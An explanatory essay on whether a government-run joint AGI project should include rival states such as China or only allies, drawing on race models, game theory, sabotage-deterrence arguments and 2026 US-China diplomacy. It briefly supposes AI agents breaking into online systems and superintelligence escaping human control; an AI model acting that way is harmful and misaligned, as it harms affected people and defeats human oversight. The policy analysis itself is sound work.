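# Joint AGI projects: including rival states or limiting membership to allies

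## The membership question and the proposals that answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that could do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Private companies, mainly in the United States and China, lead the attempt to build it. Several researchers have proposed that governments build it together through a joint AGI project that they would sponsor and oversee, but they disagree about which governments should be members. An inclusive project would have rival powers as members, above all the United States and China, while an allied project would admit only democracies or security partners. A "rival" here is a state that the founders do not trust and that could build or steal the most advanced AI, which for the United States chiefly means China.

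Some proposals define AGI more strictly than others. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, uses a strict definition, under which AI must do essentially every economically useful task that people can do, more cheaply than human experts. If it were unclear whether developers had reached AGI, an expert committee would decide. MacAskill's draft treaty is an interim one, and its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

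These plans all share some technical terms. Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day. Developers train such a model by running a vast amount of calculation over data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until it performs well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, so a thief who copies them gets the finished product without paying for the training. Compute means the chips and data centres that do this work, or the amount of calculation they perform. Engineers measure that amount in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. MacAskill's treaty would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission.

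### Why it matters who belongs

The value of membership in a joint project depends on what one expects advanced AI to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' published views into three camps, and the membership question looks different from each.

According to the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. The argument is that once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress, and each generation of systems speeds up the development of the next. A small gap between two developers then widens. The leader could also use its systems for weapons and cyber operations, and might eventually be able to disable an opponent's defences, including its means of retaliation, cheaply and at little risk. Anyone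 who accepts this argument has to conclude that a state outside the project would be at the mercy of its members, and should expect that state's government to conclude the same.

According to the extinction doctrine, AI progress will also be fast, but people will probably lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field. In that case, the builder's nationality gives little protection. Membership can change race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work or move faster because another developer may build superintelligence first. That pressure remains if the project excludes a capable rival.

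The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much of people's work without upsetting the balance of power between states. In that case, membership mostly determines who shares in the income and who has a say over the rules. These are ordinary subjects for diplomacy, and a state could accept a poor deal without fearing for its survival. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the camps overlap and that many experts hedge between them. Governments will probably have to choose members without knowing which camp is right.

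Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the collection to which MacAskill's note belongs, raises a further concern about the membership list. If AI progress accelerates enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. Its founding members would then have written something close to a constitution for people they never consulted. The series concludes that a coalition of democracies should build AGI under explicitly temporary arrangements, and that non-member states should receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. However, a non-member government that expects AGI to confer that sort of power may well doubt the coalition's assurances.

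### A democratic coalition or a global project

MacAskill states the trade-off most directly, in a note for Forethought. He uses "international project" mainly to mean a coalition of democratic countries that includes the United States, and he compares it with a project led by the United Nations. He thinks the coalition is more feasible, would make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries, and runs less risk of stalemate in the Security Council, where China and Russia hold vetoes. But he also considers it less legitimate and less likely to include China, whose exclusion could lead to racing or conflict.

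He also compares the coalition with a purely American government project, a comparison in which the advantages and drawbacks come from adding members of any kind. More countries can pool more resources, which could lengthen the lead (the time by which one developer or coalition is ahead of the next) and so allow more time to pause at a dangerous moment. They can also restrain any one member from using AI to set up a dictatorship. But adding countries also increases bureaucracy and the number of places from which secrets can leak. Including a rival with large resources would increase both the advantages and the drawbacks.

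Two of MacAskill's requirements conflict over China. Political feasibility is first on his list. Close behind it is at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, which would let the developer slow down when it needed to, if only for a few months at a time. He leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept it there. Yet the monopoly fails if a state able to train frontier models stays out and keeps training them. He therefore seeks China's cooperation in other ways. Forethought's plan invites China to join after the founding, keeps Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, and offers benefits to states that decline to join but agree to stop training such models.

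MacAskill's case for keeping control among democracies is only partly a case against including a rival. He expects democratic governments to allow more moral reflection, compromise and trade than authoritarian ones. He also expects a coalition of democracies to build in checks and balances, because each member will fear being disempowered by the others and because few democratic leaders want to rule as autocrats. The point about fear applies at least as strongly to a project that includes China, since the United States and China would each have good reason to insist on checks. The point about democratic leaders does not apply to China's. An inclusive project might therefore have strong restraints between members but weak protection for the people living under them, a danger that MacAskill's checks do not address.

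MacAskill does not quantify any of these considerations, such as how much more racing China's absence would cause or how large the concessions in a UN project would have to be. He presents the note as work in progress whose details are almost certainly wrong. It is most useful as a list of factors to weigh, with a tentative verdict.

### Six proposals compared

A state can found a joint AGI project, join it later, stay out on agreed terms, or stay out and lose access to what the project makes. MacAskill's note, Intelsat for AGI, proposes a plan named after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Under this plan, China could end up in any of those positions except founder.

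Other proposals arrange the grades of membership differently. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield favours a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. A Blueprint for middle powers would have states other than the United States and China pool their resources. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, companies would continue to develop AGI, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement to halt development. The United States and its rival, China, would lead the agreement, which would not create a joint project.

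| Proposal | Who is in | Who is out | What outsiders must stop doing | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | States that sign up to the consortium | States that do not sign | All advanced AI development outside the consortium | Nothing assured; the signatories share the benefits |
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Founders: the US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, China included, may buy in later | States that choose not to join | Training above 10^27 FLOP without permission; attacks on members | If they comply: paid access to models, trade in AI products, some equity, and commitments on sovereignty. If not: no AI-related trade |
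| Belfield's allied partnership | The US and its allies, with companies | Rivals, China above all | Frontier development without regulation that an international agency certifies | Advanced chips, if their regulation passes |
| Middle-power Blueprint | A group of middle powers | The US and China | Nothing | Possibly a supplier of frontier AI other than the two leaders |
| Bostrom's open global investment | Investors from around the world | Those who do not invest | Nothing | The chance to buy shares |
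| MIRI's US-China agreement (a halt, no project) | The US and China, with other states joining them | States that refuse to join | Work towards superintelligence, which members give up as well | No AGI to share; some assurance that others have stopped |

Plans that require outsiders to stop need a way to deal with a state that refuses. Forethought's plan would exclude that state from AI-related trade. This could do serious harm to a country with no frontier developers, which would lose its entire supply of AI. The sanction would have less effect on a country that can make its own AI, most obviously China, which is also the outsider whose restraint matters most. Open global investment and the Blueprint avoid this problem because they do not require anyone to stop, but for the same reason they leave race pressure largely unchanged. They reduce it only to the extent that owning shares in an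 American company gives Chinese investors less reason to want that company to lose.

MIRI's draft distinguishes including a rival in limits on AI from including it in joint development, though the word "inclusion" is often used for both. The United States and China could cooperate closely on limits and inspect each other's compliance without ever building a model together. A government might accept a rival as a partner in halting AI development but not in a joint project, because the rival's staff would learn how the most advanced systems work.

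### Where the United States and China stand

So far the two governments have only talked about risk. They held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, then none for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds this gap remarkable given the pace of the technology. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

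In September, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a communication channel for serious incidents, according to a White House fact sheet described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The announcement left open which incidents would call for a message and what the message would have to contain.

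VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked specialists how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report such events, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other.

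The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

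Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Xinhua account in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

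The evidence for that understanding is thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how it would work or who would monitor compliance. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue session due by November, since neither AsiaOne's nor VOA's account of what the presidents agreed mentions it.

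The announced terms do not include building AI together. The specialists who spoke to VOA did not expect the two governments even to discuss technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. MacAskill's proposal to invite China is a researcher's suggestion and does not commit any government.

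American officials have said openly that they want to stay ahead. Bessent told his interviewer that the lead of US laboratories was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said on 20 November that the two countries could work on safeguards together. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he also said "Whoever wins SI wins" in the same appearance, which is close to the dominance doctrine. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist whom the newspaper interviewed, read the American position as an attempt to manage risks jointly while Washington keeps its technological advantage. An incident channel fits that position, although Triolo warned that even the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. In a joint project, Chinese and American staff would handle such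 information together every day.

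## How bringing a rival in could end a race, and when it would not

If China became a member of a joint project, its competition with the United States would change in three ways. Fewer developers would be trying to reach AGI first. Each country would have a stake in the other's success, because it would share in whatever the project built. And each could see at least the work the other did inside the project. This last change might not help, because researchers who have modelled AI races find that seeing a rival's work can increase race pressure as well as reduce it.

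### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, m, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

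A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable either of them is. Both choose the same s, so each wins half the time. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × se/m. The cut also costs the team ε/2, because it wins half the time and a disaster is then more likely by ε. Neither team has a reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

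se/m = 1/2, and so s = m/(2e).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams choose s = 1 whenever the formula gives a higher number. The formula agrees with the paper's general result for n teams, s = m/(en).

If m = 1 and enmity (e) is 1, both teams choose a safety level (s) of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.6, safety rises to about 0.83. At an enmity of 0.5 or less, both teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears. This only requires each team to value the other's safe victory at least half as much as its own.

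The number of teams also matters. With m and e still at 1, the chance of disaster is 80% with five teams, 67% with three and 50% with two. A single team has no competitors and chooses complete safety. An allied project would get some of this benefit by merging friendly teams, but the largest drop comes from the last merger, with the rival. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and they list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. However, enmity and the number of teams are inputs to their model, so it does not show how far a joint project would reduce enmity between two governments that distrust each other.

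### Which assumptions matter most

The most important assumption for these results is that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own. Governments know a fair amount about their own laboratories and something about their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for better-informed teams give much less reassuring answers. These are the chances of disaster for two teams when m = 1:

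| Enmity | Neither team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both capabilities are known, the leading team's safety equals its advantage in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Two closely matched teams therefore take almost no precautions. An inclusive project would probably move the United States and China from the middle column towards the right-hand one, and also down the table if it reduced their enmity. Moving from the top of the middle column to the bottom right would reduce the risk from 67% to 42%, a large improvement but still far from safe. At the highest level of enmity in this table, seeing each other's work makes no difference to the risk, and it would make bitter enemies less safe if capability counted for more in the race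 (a higher m).

The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck. They find that open information is then safer than private information, except in races where a small advantage almost guarantees victory. They also consider races in which the loser's tests, too, can cause a disaster. These races are more dangerous because a careful team still suffers from its rival's carelessness, which strengthens the case for merging.

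Their historical example of a close and visible race is the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower made the speed of the American satellite programme a priority only after the Soviet launch, and the United States put up its own satellite less than four months later.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams also choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If their capabilities get ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster. When that risk is low, they race. When it is high, racing forever is no longer stable, and they hold back without any agreement. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is stable, which is where an agreement to hold back could do the most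 good.

Openness helps sustain cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a company can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its competitor reacts, so it has more reason to stop cooperating. A joint project would last for years, so a repeated game like this one is a better guide than a model of a single choice. The model is about companies that maximise profit, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

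Armstrong and colleagues' model also assumes that a team can make its system completely safe by going more slowly. In reality, scientists may not find a way to control a very advanced system, however long they take. Ending the race would give a joint project more time to look for a way, but the project would still be building a system it might be unable to control.

### Restraint as a matter of trust

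Governments can also choose not to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this choice is a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first. If both are true, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous because it could lead to war or to losing control of a system more powerful than any army. Even a controlled system could let a few people seize power at home.

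The numbers below illustrate a trust dilemma. They show one side's payoff for each combination of choices. The other side's payoffs are symmetric.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **This side races** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is at least as good as racing only if p is 2/3 or more. So two governments that both want restraint will still race if each thinks the other is only 50% likely to hold back.

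People who think a race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Swapping the 4 and the 3 in the table produces one, because racing alone becomes each side's best outcome. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Trust does not help, because a government that was certain its rival would hold back would still race. Only a penalty for racing, or a larger reward for restraint, would change the result.

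It is not obvious which game the United States and China are playing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoner's dilemma and adjust its payoffs in steps. They lower the value of mutual racing because of the risk of catastrophe, then lower the value of racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. Racing alone and mutual restraint are then worth the same. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise the value of mutual restraint to reflect the benefits of cooperation, so a reader who doubts those benefits has less reason to accept the conclusion.

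The amount of trust required is even less certain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs imply that a one-in-three chance that the other side will show restraint is enough, but they warn that only the order of their numbers matters. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs imply a threshold of one in nine, assuming that two cells in their printed table are reversed, as they appear to be.

But they also give an example that points the other way. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if the United States builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will build it. Given the 10% risk of losing control, they would hold back only if they were more than 90% sure that China would too.

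An inclusive project could reduce the trust required by improving a state's worst outcome, in which it holds back while the other side races. If a guaranteed share in the results raised that payoff from 0 to 1, the threshold in the table would fall from two-thirds to one-half. But the guarantee would have to hold even if a member broke the agreement, and a member that secretly reached AGI on its own would have little reason to hand over its partner's share.

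*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trust dilemma is only one of several possibilities. In its model, which has not yet been peer reviewed, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Both states pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough, but both race if they worry less about it, especially when they are nearly level. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. More trust would not help there, since the leader's pause is what creates that chance. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage, which supports giving a rival a stake in the project.

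Experimental evidence about laggards is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a repeated race in which risky moves brought faster progress but put only the player who made them at greater risk. Falling behind led players to make more of these moves. An AGI disaster, however, could harm both sides. A real laggard might be more cautious for that reason, or less so if it thought the leader's victory would be just as bad.

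### How an inclusive race could continue

Membership does not stop a government from running another AGI programme in secret. Each member would see what its partner's scientists did in the shared laboratory, but not what they did elsewhere. A secret programme would restore the second team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a small gap between teams leads both to cut back on safety. The secret programme would probably be close behind the joint project, because its staff could use methods that their colleagues had learned there.

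States have hidden dangerous programmes before. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons in closed cities missing from most maps, although it had joined the treaty banning them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe South Africa's nuclear programme, which began in 1971. When South Africa refused inspections, the United States grew suspicious and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it. South Africa still assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had made five more by 1990.

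Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence programme would be much harder to hide. With present methods it would need many researchers, specialised chips, large amounts of electricity and huge data centres that satellites can see. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on the chips could provide further evidence. Katzke and Futerman accept that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far less compute. A country with a large AI industry also has an innocent explanation for its data centres, and satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a forbidden model.

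Suspicion can do damage even when it is mostly unfounded. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. The United States built up its own force in response. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four, but it still had more than 1,000 by 1965. If members of a joint project made a similar mistake about each other, each could start a secret programme to protect itself against a rival programme that did not exist.

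Private companies are a more visible problem. A government that joined a project might still let its own companies continue developing AGI. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case, adding a joint project to one American and one Chinese developer would raise the number of teams from two to three and the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. To end the race, both governments would have to stop their companies' frontier work or absorb it into the project, as MAGIC's ban on outside development would require.

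Even then, some competition would remain. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which considers merging only Western developers, points out that teams within a single project can still race each other. It adds that governments could reduce racing between separate companies through regulation, and that companies sometimes compete to be safer. Merging them may therefore reduce race pressure less than the drop in the number of developers suggests. These points also apply to a merger that includes China, and the teams in that project might report to different governments.

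A member could also learn from the project and then leave. Whatever it took with it would narrow the gap between the two sides, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, rivals are most likely to race when they are nearly equal. An inclusive project that broke down late could therefore leave the world in more danger than if it had never existed. The temptation to leave would probably grow as AGI came closer, because a member would have less left to learn from its partners and a shorter wait for the rewards of building AGI first.

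Excluding the rival does not reliably preserve the gap either, because a rival that steals the model weights closes it without accepting any of the obligations of membership. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes games in which participants played governments and companies. The theft of model weights or technical secrets was one of the most common events in these games, and good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate. Role-playing games are, however, weak evidence of what governments would do.

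### Whether a verified treaty would do as well

The strongest objection to an inclusive project is that the checks it requires could make it unnecessary. To trust the project, each government would have to verify that its partner was not training frontier models elsewhere. If it could do that, the two governments could instead agree to stop training such models and inspect each other, without building a joint laboratory. MIRI's draft agreement proposes this, and Katzke and Futerman recommend something close to it. They argue that in a trust dilemma inspections do not have to be perfect, because they need only make each side confident enough of the other's restraint.

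Katzke and Futerman, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, point out that inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying but not so much that they endanger its security. They think a treaty limited to superintelligence could meet both requirements if, for example, states kept their largest training centres apart from the computers that run military AI. A joint laboratory would need similar inspections and would reveal more, because the two sides' scientists would work together.

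If all frontier training had to take place in the joint project, any large training run elsewhere would break the rules. Inspectors who found one would not have to judge whether the model was safe or what its owner intended. In this respect, inspection would be simpler than under a treaty that lets each country continue training under agreed safety rules, but no simpler than under a treaty that halts all frontier training.

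Governments can also give each other a stake in success without a shared laboratory. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so neither has to rely on the other's promises, and the bargain does not need perfect monitoring. But when the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the laggard is neither too far behind nor too close. Presumably a laggard that is far behind has too little to bargain with, while one that is close would rather try to win. A bargain with China would therefore require its distance from the leader to fall within that range.

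Sharing the profits of AGI might have a similar effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies Armstrong and colleagues' model to a commitment by developers to share exceptional profits. Such a commitment would reduce enmity by making a rival's victory more valuable to the loser. It would do less to reduce the enmity of a government that mainly feared military defeat.

Members of a treaty to halt AGI development would give up whatever benefits AGI might bring, and they might grow impatient, especially if they thought the danger had passed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that better chips and more efficient methods would eventually let developers make progress without huge data centres, which would make cheating easier to hide. A joint project could keep improving its own systems to stay ahead of a member that cheated, but it would then be developing the technology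 that a halt is meant to hold back.

The case for a shared laboratory is strongest when both governments want AGI soon and already have good ways to inspect each other. If they would rather wait, a verified treaty with some sharing of benefits relieves most of the same pressure to race, without either side having to train the other's scientists.

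## How an allied project could provoke a rival one

An allied project would leave China outside, so its effect on safety depends heavily on how Chinese leaders would respond. Suppose the United States and the eight other founders in Forethought's plan announced that they were pooling their compute to build AGI. Chinese officials could see the data centres, the recruitment of scientists and a membership list made up almost entirely of American military allies. They could also read that the founders wanted a temporary monopoly on AGI, but they could not verify that the monopoly was meant to let the developer slow down.

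If Chinese leaders concluded that the allied project might give its members military dominance, they could speed up China's own programme, recruit partners for a rival one, or try to stop the allied project by sabotage or force. Any of these responses would alarm the allies. A Chinese crash programme, for example, would shorten the allies' lead and seem to prove that they had been right to keep China out. The allies would have less time for safety work and less interest in negotiating.

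### Why a defensive project can look like an attack

This spiral is a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive step looks threatening to another, and the other's response leaves both less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence, which makes waiting dangerous, and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

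AGI development comes close to meeting the condition about telling them apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs visible infrastructure, whereas the military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical. To separate them, inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. That might work for an AI that guides drones, but it would do little about a general model that its owners could turn to any purpose after training.

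It is less certain that AGI would favour attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects the main fears: AI might help to invent biological weapons, locate the submarines and mobile launchers that a country needs for nuclear retaliation, or run a missile defence without gaps. James Fearon, writing in the RAND collection, thinks a well-prepared nuclear power could defeat any attempt to disarm it by using decoys, moving its weapons unpredictably and disconnecting its control systems from outside networks. The attacker could also never rehearse the real operation. If he is right, China could fall far behind economically and still be safe from invasion.

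But Chinese leaders would have to believe this. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that stability depends on what leaders expect the technology to do, regardless of what it can do. AI is easy to misjudge because, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count it like missiles or aircraft, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise.

Including allies could make the project more or less alarming to China than a purely American one. Forethought's proposed founding members include the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and South Korea, which makes much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. A coalition that controlled these supplies could slow China's progress while speeding up its own. But for AGI to be used against China, nine governments would have to agree, or one would have to plan it without the others noticing. If MacAskill is right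 that members would restrain each other, Chinese leaders might have less to fear from the coalition than from a project that answered only to an American president. As outsiders, however, they would have to take those restraints on trust, and they might expect the smaller members to defer to the largest.

### Whether a rival would attack the project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that a rival would use sabotage. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to superintelligence threatens the others because it may dominate them if it keeps control of its system and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this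 has a reason not to try. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

A rival would begin with spying. Insiders or hackers could then secretly sabotage a model's training, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt a project could protect itself. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and its staff could still betray the project. The group believes this standoff already exists and requires no treaty, but wants governments to stabilise it through inspections and agreed limits on escalation.

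"Superintelligence Strategy" groups an international consortium to develop AI with an American "Manhattan Project", since both would seek a monopoly. Its account of how China would react concerns the American project, but it also applies to a coalition of allies, which would leave China facing a similar imbalance. It would not apply if China were a full member, because sabotage would then damage China's own laboratory.

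AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of Katzke and Futerman's argument, suggests that Chinese leaders might choose a limited conventional attack, or even a small nuclear one, hoping it would be too limited to trigger full nuclear retaliation. Secrecy would not protect the project, because a programme that large is hard to hide.

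A simple sum shows what these predictions depend on. Let p be the chance that the project, if left alone, would let its members dominate the outsider, and let L be the outsider's loss in that case. Let q be the chance that an attack would stop the project, and c the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. An attack is worthwhile only if

q × p × L > c.

Suppose L is 100, p is 0.3 and q is 0.5. The left side is then 15, so the outsider attacks only if it would lose less than 15 by doing so. It would lose far more than that in a war between nuclear powers, perhaps more than it would lose by being dominated. It might lose almost nothing from a cyberattack that nobody could trace. The numbers are only illustrative, but covert sabotage seems much more likely than bombing.

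Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack into three groups, each changing a different part of this sum. Hardening or hiding the data centres lowers q. A threat of retaliation raises c, except where the victim cannot tell who was responsible. Reassurance, such as openness about the project or an agreement to share technology, lowers p or L. Forming a coalition affects several terms at once. More resources make success more likely, which raises p. More sites may make the project harder to stop, but they also give spies more ways in. Bombing a data centre in Germany or the Netherlands would mean attacking a NATO member, which raises c for an open attack but does little to deter a hidden cyberattack.

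Rendall and colleagues doubt the prediction because governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over activity that appears harmless. But they do not rule out an attack, particularly if one side's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. They point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a decisive disadvantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would rest on missiles alone and be dangerously unstable.

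Better defences would therefore make a covert attack less likely to succeed, leaving an open attack as the only option. Even so, the allies could not rely on deterrence to protect a project, or on an attack to end one. They should expect China to spy on them and perhaps to interfere with training, and such interference might be hard to tell from an ordinary technical fault.

### Is China already racing?

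If China were already doing everything it could to reach AGI first, an allied project could provoke little extra effort. Many people in Washington talk as though this were the case. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Graham Allison, a political scientist who studies wars between rising and established powers, places AI at the forefront of an exceptionally fierce rivalry that he thinks the United States can win.

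Someone who holds this view can add that Chinese leaders already have many reasons to feel provoked. American companies lead the field, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and Trump talks openly of winning the AI race. Beijing would learn little from the announcement of an allied project that it did not already suspect.

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China does not appear to be racing, "at any rate in public", and see nothing like the secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from lighter regulation and know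 more about AI than the officials they lobby. Groups in that position have exaggerated foreign threats before, as the US Air Force did with Soviet missiles in 1957.

Chinese official documents mostly fit this reading. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for using AI across the economy, including a 90% adoption rate for AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2030. The plan aims to spread the technology, not to reach AGI first. In July 2026 Xi called for AI to remain under human control and compared its development to a symphony of international cooperation rather than a solo, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site. He also objected to countries stretching national security to cover AI and putting their own security above others'.

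These speeches and plans are weak evidence about what China is doing in private, since a government that was racing would have reason to say the same things. There is also some evidence that China is racing. Its national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has openly pursued AGI since its founding in 2023. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which seems an odd thing to do in a race for dominance, but a developer that is behind can gain users and outside help this way. A shortage of chips may also be holding back a government that would otherwise race.

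Even US policy in the race has been less consistent than its slogans. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States repeatedly loosened its chip controls, at one point allowing sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China. The Commerce Department, however, tightened the controls in November 2026.

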